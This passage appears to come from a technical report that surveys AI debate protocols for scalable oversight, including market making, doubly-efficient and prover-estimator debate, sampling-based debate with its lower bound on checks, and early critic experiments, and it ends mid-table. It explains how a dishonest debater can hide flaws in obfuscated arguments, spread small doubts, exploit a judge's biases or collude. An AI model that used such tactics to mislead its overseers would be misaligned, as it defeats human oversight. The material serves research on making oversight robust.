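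Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's framework can represent such difficulties as prices, and they give an example in which prices defeat the scheme. A true and useful fact would improve the evaluator's decision by 1 point, but another copy can discredit it with misleading information at a low price, and correcting that information costs 100 points. No copy will pay that much, so the first copy never reveals the fact. They hope to prove a limit on how bad the outcome can get, based on the cost of defending correct information. Prices can also protect a falsehood. If a misleading claim can be made at a low price and correcting it costs 100 points, no copy will correct it to improve the decision by 1 point, and the copy that made the claim keeps its reward.

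## Prover-estimator debate: paying for errors in stated probabilities

In both debate and market making, an opponent who can't find the flaw can offer only a general doubt, which applies equally to true arguments. Two newer protocols are designed to avoid this problem. Doubly-efficient debate makes the search feasible by having a debater write out every step. Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent win without finding the flaw if it can say how likely each step is to contain the flaw.

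### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one model writes out its entire argument. The other model reads it and names a step that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of human judgements stays constant. An honest opponent can find any flaw by reading every step, so it wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

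People disagree about many judgements, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. One model reviews the literature, leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method, and states a 3/4 chance that a human rater would agree about the flaw. If the other model challenges that probability, human raters assess the flaw, and the first model wins if close to three quarters of them agree with it.

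The number of ratings this version needs grows with K², where K limits how far the final answer can move when all the human judgements move slightly. If the conclusion is sensitive to every one of T judgements, K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves the judge no work. Even with K = 1, the published rules require a fixed but large number of ratings of the disputed step, about 20 million. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for practical constants.

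The main burden falls on the debater who writes the argument. If each claim splits into q subclaims at each of d levels, the full argument has q^d steps, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls that running time infeasible in most cases. With twelve subclaims at each of ten levels, the debater would have to write about 62 billion steps. Some computations may have no written version that a human could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ended by asking whether a protocol could work without the full written argument and still give the honest debater a computationally feasible way to win.

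### Alice splits the claim and Bob estimates

Prover-estimator debate partly answers that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. This section gives the corrected rules and theorem.

Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, does not choose what to attack. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice decides which one to examine next. The debate runs as follows:

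1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability for her answer. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob states probabilities for them.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the current claim and compares this with his earlier figure. Alice earns the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. She earns nothing if she said "about right".
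5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.

At the bottom of the tree, the judge checks the last claim directly, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability. A fresh copy of Alice supplies the evidence for this check. It hasn't seen the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise at every level.

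Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false. Neither model can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which one. In prover-estimator debate, he gives the claim a zero per cent chance of being true and each subclaim a 99 per cent chance, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

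She now picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 99 per cent is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the subclaim is true, and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case she has picked the false one and loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, whatever the stakes.

Alice can split the chosen subclaim into another 100 and hide the possible flaw again. Bob has only 1 per cent doubt to divide among them, so he assigns 0.01 per cent to each. In general, his error on a typical choice is 1/q after the first split and at most 1/q² after the second.

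Bob's remark that exactly one subclaim is false is essential, because if he treated the subclaims as independent, 100 probabilities of 99 per cent would imply a 37 per cent chance that all were true, which contradicts his view that the claim is false. The rules therefore let him make each probability depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. This amounts to stating a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers.

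### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Most arguments don't hide their flaws so evenly across their steps. Alice may suspect some steps more than others, and if Bob's probabilities don't reflect this, she will exploit the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that Alice be unable to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, which is much weaker than requiring the probabilities to be correct.

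A weather forecaster who says "30 per cent" is never exactly right, because it either rains or it doesn't. But someone betting against the forecaster can make money only by identifying days when it rains more or less often than the forecasts imply. If nobody with similar knowledge can do this, the forecasts are as good as the truth for betting.

The formal definition uses tests that Alice can run with a little extra computation. Each test is run on the true answers and on answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Bob succeeds if, for every test, the average results on the two differ by less than some small amount δ. In the example with 100 subclaims, a test that picked out the false one would make Bob fail, but Alice has no such test.

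The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Each time one of Alice's tests reveals a systematic error, Bob is adjusted to reduce it. Standard results on this kind of gradual correction limit the number of adjustments he can need. His final strategy is a modest program that uses Alice's abilities.

But nobody can carry out this construction, because finding the systematic errors in Bob's probabilities requires the true answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain for hard questions. The proof shows that a good Bob exists and needs not much more computing power than Alice, but finding him is left to training.

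The proof also assumes that Alice has no knowledge Bob lacks. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked about this under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post introducing the protocol: what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't? Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, as in the original debate proposal, and that Bob should be able to read Alice's thoughts or context.

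### How far small doubts can move a conclusion

So far we have assumed an honest Bob and a dishonest Alice. The protocol also has to stop a dishonest Bob from rejecting true claims by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. Whether he can do this depends on the argument.

Suppose Alice claims most of twelve studies support a treatment. Eight do and four don't, so she is right. Bob wants to deny her claim while staying as close to the truth as he can on each study. A tie is enough to defeat the claim, so he says exactly two of the eight favourable studies are wrong, with every pair equally likely. The claim then fails in every case he considers possible, although he gives each favourable study only a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

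To shift the conclusion by 1, Bob has to misstate his doubt about at least one study by at least 0.25. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight studies are mistaken, so his doubts about them must add up to at least 2, or 0.25 each on average.

The ratio between these numbers is ρ, the measure of stability. An argument is ρ-stable if having every subclaim's probability within ε of the truth guarantees that the conclusion's probability is within ρ × ε of the truth. A low ρ means a robust argument. When two thirds of the studies are in favour, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because Bob has to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones. A closer vote is less stable. When seven of twelve studies are in favour, Bob needs to overturn only one of the seven, so ρ rises to 7.

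An argument in which every step has to hold is much worse. If it has n steps, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and doubt each by only 1/n, so ρ = n. The July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains the measure by contrasting majority votes with arguments that need every step, where a single mistake that overturns the outcome is much easier to hide.

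### Why the stakes rise

In the studies example, Bob could turn a complete lie about the conclusion into an error of 1/4 about each study. If each study's reliability depends on another such vote, he can reduce the error to 1/16 at the next level. Alice therefore needs stakes that grow as fast as his errors shrink, and the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at each level.

With two levels of splitting and ρ = 4, the reward for Bob's initial agreement is 1/64. The stake is 1/16 when Alice disputes his probability for the main claim, 1/4 for a subclaim and 1 for a claim at the bottom. Alice's answer is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 0. He can return to the truth immediately or one level further down, or he can keep lying until the judge steps in.

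| Where Bob's lie comes to light | His error there | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gives correct probabilities for the subclaims | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| He gives correct probabilities one level further down | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| The judge checks a claim at the bottom | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Bob loses 1/16 whichever he chooses. If he had agreed with Alice from the start, he would have lost only 1/64.

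Without stability, Bob would do better by being dishonest. Suppose the stakes are the same, but each claim rests on 100 steps that all have to hold. Bob can shrink his error to 1/100 and then to 1/10,000. When the judge finally checks a claim, Alice gains 0.0001, whereas Bob would have lost 1/64, or about 0.016, by telling the truth. The stakes would have to grow a hundredfold at each level to deter him.

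### The theorem and its cost

The theorem has two parts. For completeness, Alice needs to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be ρ-stable at every split. On all but a small fraction of questions, she can then guarantee herself an average payoff, over the protocol's random draws, of

honest Alice's payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels. This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

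For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about stability, and Alice may split her claims in any way she likes. For every strategy she might adopt, some Bob keeps her average payoff below a limit:

Alice's payoff < (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

η is a margin that designers can shrink by giving Bob more computing power. If Alice lies on every question, she earns less than η. If she lies on a fifth of them, she earns at most four fifths of the honest payoff, plus η. The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so the protocol can still reward Alice for a particular lie.

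The order of the two strategies matters because Bob's is a response to Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

Bob's strategy needs a program of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²)

where n is the length of the question and O(…) means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The term 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to handle every combination of answers to the q subclaims. It does not grow with the depth of the argument, but it limits how many subclaims Alice can use at each split. With twelve subclaims it is already about 69 billion.

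The margin η also adds a lot of computation, because it has to be smaller than Alice's honest payoff. Otherwise, the limit on her payoff would not separate truth from lies. With twelve subclaims at each of ten levels and ρ = 4, the honest payoff is about 1 in 4.2 million, so 1/η² exceeds 17 trillion. By this formula, Bob would use far less computation if he read all 62 billion steps.

Under the formula, Bob saves computing only on wider and deeper arguments. Each extra level multiplies 1/η² by ρ² and the number of steps in the full argument by q. With ρ = 4, extra depth helps Bob only when q is more than 16, and at q = 17 the term 2^(3q) is about two quadrillion. The proof gives these figures as upper limits, and a trained network might estimate probabilities well with much less computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much Bob really needs. That question is separate from how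 many checks any protocol needs to catch a hidden flaw.

### True arguments that lose

The stability requirement excludes many honest arguments. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and the meaning of a contract can depend on one comma. If Alice's argument splits into twelve steps at each of ten levels, and all of them have to hold, her guaranteed payoff falls from 1 in 4.2 million to 1 in 743 billion. That is smaller than the chance of picking one particular step at random from the argument's 62 billion, so the protocol gives her no useful protection.

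Alice needs only one stable way to make her case, and training should lead her to prefer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to test coverage in software. Bob may doubt that any single test shows the code is correct, but enough tests together can make its correctness likely. If Alice has written code that fails in ways neither of them can locate, Bob can put low probabilities on her claims, and she won't reliably find a probability that is unreasonable.

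Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a general way to make an argument stable, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Wherever the argument depends on a judgement, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If she supplies eleven pieces, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion times.

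That figure holds only if the pieces of evidence fail independently. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* gives a hypothetical example in which all eleven pieces share a blind spot, such as a common source, that makes them fail together in 1 per cent of cases. Each piece still has an error rate of 1 per cent, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual, but the majority is now also wrong 1 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't establish independence just by answering more questions of the same kind; someone has to understand where the evidence came from.

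Alice also has to know the answers to her subclaims. Irving explained in the forum post's discussion that, without this condition, one could re-encode any computation mathematically so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. The re-encoded argument would have plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might not be able to compute any of it.

### The error in the first version

The first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities Bob gives subclaims given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which average over those earlier answers. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, which affected the main theorem, and joined the paper as authors after fixing it.

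A subclaim's marginal and conditional probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose 100 subclaims are all true, and Bob says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His marginal probability for every subclaim is off by only 0.01. But given that the first 99 are true, his conditional probability for the last one is zero, which is off by 1. The new definition covers this case, but the old one did not, because it considered only cases in which all the conditional probabilities were close to the truth.

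The correction also relaxed the theorem's stability requirement. In the old version, errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post gives the example of an argument where 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim justifies 95 per cent confidence in the main claim. The new version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and Alice's guaranteed payoff falls accordingly.

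### Does this solve the obfuscated arguments problem?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes admired the technical work but wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

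Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked why she was unmoved. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments threaten only completeness, and that the result should significantly change those people's views. Alternatively, he suggested, she might think the proof of Bob's existence was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original post with Christiano asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

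Barnes is right about those examples. The proof behind the primality test is a long argument whose lemmas all have to hold, and a dishonest Bob can doubt each of them slightly. But the theorem identifies a class of long arguments in which an honest Alice can win without writing everything out, so it isn't a blanket refusal to trust long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

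The first of Barnes's two broad reasons for hope was that the problem might rarely come up. Her recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, or honest debaters might usually have a compact and stable argument available. She thought it plausible that the honest players in her own experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that translates a language without having seen any translations and so can't justify its choices to a person.

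She also hopes for a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look if a flaw existed. They would know where to look in the primality proof, but not in the factoring argument. With such a protocol, the judge could trust some long, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

Irving agreed with Barnes and said that experiments since her original work had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. He wanted more trials with human participants and better datasets. Barnes preferred experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wanted researchers to ask whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not the judge. Debaters would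 have to argue from a sense of which proofs are natural, and he was not sure what would count as independent evidence for such questions.

### Training a small model on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, implemented the protocol with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, one playing Alice and the other Bob. The two debated multiple-choice questions about long passages of text, and larger models stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou updated Bob every training round and Alice every fifth round, for up to 100 rounds.

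Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning, and that the models either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and training, since a game can have an honest equilibrium that gradually adjusting a network never reaches.

This is a real concern, since the proof gives no practical way to construct Bob. But the experiment is weak evidence that larger models would fail too. Guan and Hou deny that the failure is just a matter of scale, yet before training, their Bob sometimes did not output a valid probability. They also trained Bob on a larger model's verdicts about the subclaims, which designers would not have for subclaims that are too hard to check. The experiment tested whether small models learn the game. It has little bearing on flaws that neither side can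 feasibly find, because a reader can settle its questions by going back to the passage.

### Bob's probabilities as prices

Prover-estimator debate resembles a market in which Bob quotes prices and Alice trades on the ones she thinks are wrong. (The comparison is this report's own.) If Bob gives a subclaim a 70 per cent chance and Alice says this is too low, it is like buying a share for 0.70. She gains 0.30 of the stake if the judge finds the subclaim true and loses 0.70 of it if the judge finds the subclaim false. Saying "too high" is like selling the share.

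In market making, Adv is rewarded for any movement in M's prediction, whereas Alice has to name the direction in advance and is penalized if she is wrong, so she can't consistently gain from movements she can't predict.

The two schemes also score probabilities differently. If an obfuscated argument would convince the judge that an unsafe bridge is safe, M has to predict that mistake, while Bob can keep his probability near zero because the judge rules only on the single step at the bottom, not on how convincing the whole argument is. If the argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, Bob gives each step about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and Alice gains only if she knows which of his doubts are misplaced.

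If the bridge is safe but Alice's case rests on 1,024 steps that all have to hold, a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities. Alice knows that each is slightly too low, but she gains only about 0.001 of the stake by saying so. As in market making, the two bridges look almost alike, and here the protocol in effect rejects both. Alice does better if she can point to twelve independent load tests, of which eight support her. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to misstate the probability of at least one of those eight by 0.25 or more, and she can get him penalized for that error.

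Prover-estimator debate still relies on the judge at the bottom of the tree. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined people who consistently rate pleasantly worded claims as likely and unpleasantly worded ones as unlikely. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. If Bob predicts the judge's biased answers, his probabilities will contradict each other, and if he keeps them consistent, he will disagree with the judge. Alice benefits in both cases. Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if the judge examined every branch of the tree, and that protocols designed to withstand particular kinds of systematic error might handle part of the problem.

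## How many checks any protocol needs to catch a hidden flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt to Alice's current strategy and may need more computation than reading her whole argument would take. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen replace Bob's estimates with random sampling. They also prove that, if the only way to learn about people's judgements is to ask for them, no protocol can find hidden flaws with far fewer checks than theirs.

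### Sampling instead of estimating

The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. If her answers don't produce her claim under that rule, she loses.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
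4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. This becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.

After d levels, the judge checks the current claim directly, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

In the example of the twelve studies, Alice says that eight support a treatment. If she is wrong that most of the twelve do, then at most six do, and she is wrong about at least two of the eight. If Bob picks one of the eight at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she is wrong about. He doesn't have to read the studies or suspect any of them, whereas in the original game of Irving and colleagues he had to know which subclaim was false.

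If Alice lists 50 of 99 papers, a single error among the 50 overturns her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure there is none. The rules let him point out how fragile the claim is, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers support her. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction because human judgements are imprecise, and they think one should be very suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every one of them being right.

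### Measuring how fragile a conclusion is

ρ is the limit on fractional block sensitivity, which also measures stability in prover-estimator debate. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would overturn her conclusion. In the twelve-study example, any two favourable studies form a sensitive block.

Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight one can give to the sensitive blocks without putting more than 1 on any single answer. As a linear program:

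maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B, where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each answer, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

The eight favourable studies form 28 pairs, and each study belongs to seven of them. A weight of 1/7 on every pair gives each study a total weight of 1, and the weights on all the pairs sum to 28/7 = 4. The weights are equal, as in prover-estimator debate, where Bob lied about the same studies by treating every pair as equally likely to be wrong.

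Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight t(i) to each answer instead of each block:

minimise Σ t(i) over all answers i, where every t(i) ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1

In the example of the studies, the solution gives each favourable study a weight of 1/2 and each of the other four a weight of 0. The weights of any two favourable studies then add up to 1, and the total is again 4. Bob divides each weight by the total to get his sampling probabilities, so he picks each favourable study with probability 1/8. In general, every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1 and the total is at most ρ, so he picks from any given block with probability at least 1/ρ.

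Bob can check some answers with higher probability than others. Suppose Alice's conclusion also requires that a database used by all twelve studies is genuine. One false answer about the database would overturn her conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total weight rises to 5. Bob now checks the database with probability 1/5 and each favourable study with probability 1/10. Whether Alice is lying about the database or about two studies, he has a 1 in 5 chance of picking a false answer.

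The table compares three arguments with 99 parts each.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| 99 steps all have to hold | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is false. Her answers to the subclaims produce it under the agreed rule, but the correct answers would not, so she is wrong about at least one subclaim. Correcting all her errors at once would overturn her conclusion, which means that her errors form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels:

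chance that Alice loses ≥ 1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs, each with one check by the judge, catch a false claim 95 per cent of the time. A full tree in which claims split into 99 subclaims at each of three levels has 970,299 leaves, or claims at the bottom.

So few checks are enough because a false conclusion in a robust argument needs many false leaves. If each of the three levels is a vote of 66 to 33, Alice has to be wrong about at least 17 subclaims, at least 17 parts of each subclaim, and at least 17 leaves under each part, which makes at least 4,913 false leaves. If all 99 parts have to hold at every level, one false leaf is enough to make the conclusion false, and Bob's chance of reaching it is 1 in 970,299 per run.

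The factors for the levels multiply, so one fragile level doesn't necessarily make an argument impractical to check. If one level has 99 necessary steps and the other two are two-thirds votes, Bob's chance is still about 1 in 1,600, though the designers would have to raise the limit on ρ to allow this. But even robust arguments take many judgements to check if they have many levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the guaranteed chance is about 1 in a million per run, so a reliable verdict would take millions of judgements.

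This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average, and because Bob's sampling rule works against every Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt to her. An honest Alice also wins against every Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and has a robust way to split each claim. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable, but their results are purely theoretical.

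### Why no protocol can do much better

To find out whether a better protocol could work with fewer checks, Li and colleagues make the checking side as strong as possible. Bob is honest and works with the judge as one team. The team sees the whole argument tree, can question Alice freely, and can choose each check based on the earlier ones. In the proof, only requests for a human judgement count as checks.

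Suppose the claim is true, every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the team makes m checks. Then there is a sensitive block of leaves that the team looks into with probability at most m/ρ^d. Now suppose the leaves in that block had the opposite answers and Alice behaved as before. The claim would be false, but the team could notice only by checking a leaf in the block. Its chance of accepting the claim therefore differs between the two cases by at most m/ρ^d.

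A team that errs with probability at most ε accepts the true claim at least 1 − ε of the time and the false one at most ε of the time. The difference is at least 1 − 2ε, so:

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5 per cent error rate, any protocol needs at least 58 checks, while Bob's sampling needs about 190. If all 99 parts must hold at each of three levels, the minimum rises to 873,270 checks, or nine tenths of the tree.

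This count includes Bob's checks as well as the judge's. The judge may need to make very few if Bob already knows where the error is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the answer depends on a circuit of a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate and three bits from Alice's record, for the gate's output and its two inputs. These 23 bits are enough because Bob does the searching, which the paper doesn't count. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

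In doubly-efficient debate, too, the judge checks only one step, and the lower bound applies to Bob's search for it.

### What the bound assumes

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the team can find out what people would say about a leaf only by asking them, and learns nothing about the other leaves from the answer. A real reviewer often knows which kinds of step tend to go wrong and may find a flaw on the first check. The theorem rules out a method that reliably finds the flaw with fewer checks wherever it is, but some flawed arguments may still take far fewer.

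The leaves must also be different questions. If 99 necessary steps are all the same question, one check settles them all. The theorem applies to a given argument tree, so if the same claim also has a robust argument, Alice can use that one.

Like most formal work on debate, the proof treats human judgements as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person questioning a single model and does not make this assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Both error rates have to be supplied for each application.

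Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the limit. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice to exploit the limits on her computing power. Researchers could also drop the black-box assumption. Classical proof systems become much stronger when the verifier can inspect how a computation works, but for human judgement the verifier would have to "read the code" behind it, which they find implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

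*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how far such an assumption could reduce the number of checks. In its protocol, a single untrusted model has to convince the verifier, because Chen and colleagues doubt that designers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. If the judgements follow a low-degree polynomial and the model has limited computing power, the verifier needs only one judgement. The values of such a polynomial constrain one another, much as two points on a straight line fix all the others. It is unclear whether human judgement has this kind of structure. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards handling judgements that a simple machine learning model could learn.

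They also cover computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can spot-check these, and in their most efficient protocol the number of checks doubles when the tolerated fraction halves. For computations without this tolerance, they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model system of this kind can work in general, because the verifier may have to check every judgement. Li and colleagues' bound shows that adding an honest second debater does not remove this difficulty.

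### What payment can still change

The lower bound holds whatever the rewards are, because it assumes that Bob is already honest and uses his checks as well as anyone could. In the earlier tree of 970,299 leaves, where every step has to hold, suppose Bob makes 100 checks. The team's chance of accepting a true claim and its chance of accepting a false one can then differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points. A larger prize might persuade him to make 200,000 checks, but that would raise the limit to only 21 points. To reach a difference of 90 points, he would have to check nine tenths of the leaves. In this model, a reward can help with long arguments of this kind only by getting Bob to check more leaves.

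Payment can, however, influence which argument Alice chooses. As in prover-estimator debate, it gives her a reason to look for a robust one.

### Does the bound cover market making?

The theorem is about debate over a fixed argument tree, which market making doesn't require, but it can still apply to part of a market-making run. Suppose Adv has given the judge a 1,024-step argument that a bridge is safe, and treat M, the judge and the later Adv as one team of checkers. If the team can learn about each step only by asking about it separately, it needs at least 922 checks to tell a sound argument from one with a false step at a 5 per cent error rate. With 100 checks, its chances of accepting the two arguments differ by at most 10 percentage points.

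This only suggests a similar limit for market making as a whole. M's task is to predict the judge, and it may do so accurately without anyone checking a step, so its prediction can settle long before the 922nd check. If it does, it can't reliably distinguish safe bridges from unsafe ones using that argument alone. M might also learn during training how judgements on different questions are related, which the black-box assumption excludes, and Adv can abandon the long argument and bring up other evidence. A proof for market making would have to account for how M learns and when a run stops.

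### Learning what the judge will accept

The lower bound is on the number of checks needed for a single claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers debaters give while they are still learning how the judge decides. In each round, a proposer answers a question and exchanges arguments with a responder. Both then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer.

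The results depend on how designers score the responder. When the proposer has a correct answer and an irrefutable argument, the responder loses whatever it does. In the worst case this happens in every round, so if designers score responders by their worst-case losses, every responder gets the same score, including one that never objects.

Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth. With the other, the judge sides with whatever the responder says. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only when it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument. If the responder agrees, the proposer wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever. Scoring the responder by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided,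 makes it always object, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Minimizing regret can fail too. In another example, the verdict on one question reveals the correct answer whatever the debaters argue. On the other questions, the proposer knows the answer but has to guess which of two arguments will hold up, so it can lose half the time. Because its worst case is already this bad, the proposer can keep guessing on the first question and still count as optimal. If that question comes up in every round, the proposer is wrong half the time, whereas cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

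Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate deserves more attention. The example is weak evidence against adversarial training in practice, since an ordinary learning method would soon learn the answer to the easy question. Cooperation is also hard to reward. In the theory, cooperating debaters share the goal of giving few wrong answers, but designers can't tell which answers are wrong. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's approval would encourage the collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

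A judge's mistakes can greatly increase the number of checks needed and the number of wrong answers given. Suppose the answer to a question is yes if one of 100 possible arguments is decisive, and no otherwise. The debaters can try two arguments per round. With a reliable judge, they can try all 100 in 50 rounds and give at most 25 wrong answers by alternating between yes and no. If the judge may overlook the decisive argument the first ten times it appears, the debaters have to try every argument eleven times to rule it out, and they give roughly ten times as many wrong answers.

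In general, if debaters would make d mistakes with a reliable judge, k misjudged rounds can raise that to a number proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers afterwards, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. Debaters are more vulnerable because the verdict is their only feedback. If a debater points out a false step and the judge misses the flaw, the debater gets the same feedback as if the step were sound.

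## What human and AI critics have found in experiments

In debate experiments, a critic is a model that assesses or attacks another model's answer. Researchers usually report how often the judge, or a model trained on the judge's verdicts, is right. A poor result can mean that the critic missed the flaw or had nothing to gain by showing it, or that the judge failed to recognise it. Some researchers only instruct their models, which shows what critics find and judges recognise without reward. Others train the critic, which shows what reward adds.

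### What critics find without a reward

Much of this work relies on an assumption that appears in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024): debates between more capable models should produce more accurate verdicts, as long as models get better at refuting arguments as quickly as they get better at making them. It is not obvious that they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Model critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

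In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model, the proposer, solve a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and stated whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers did not train any of the models or assign the critic a side. For comparison, they ran consultancy, a format in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

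The problems were 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The table shows, in hundredths, how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

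| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
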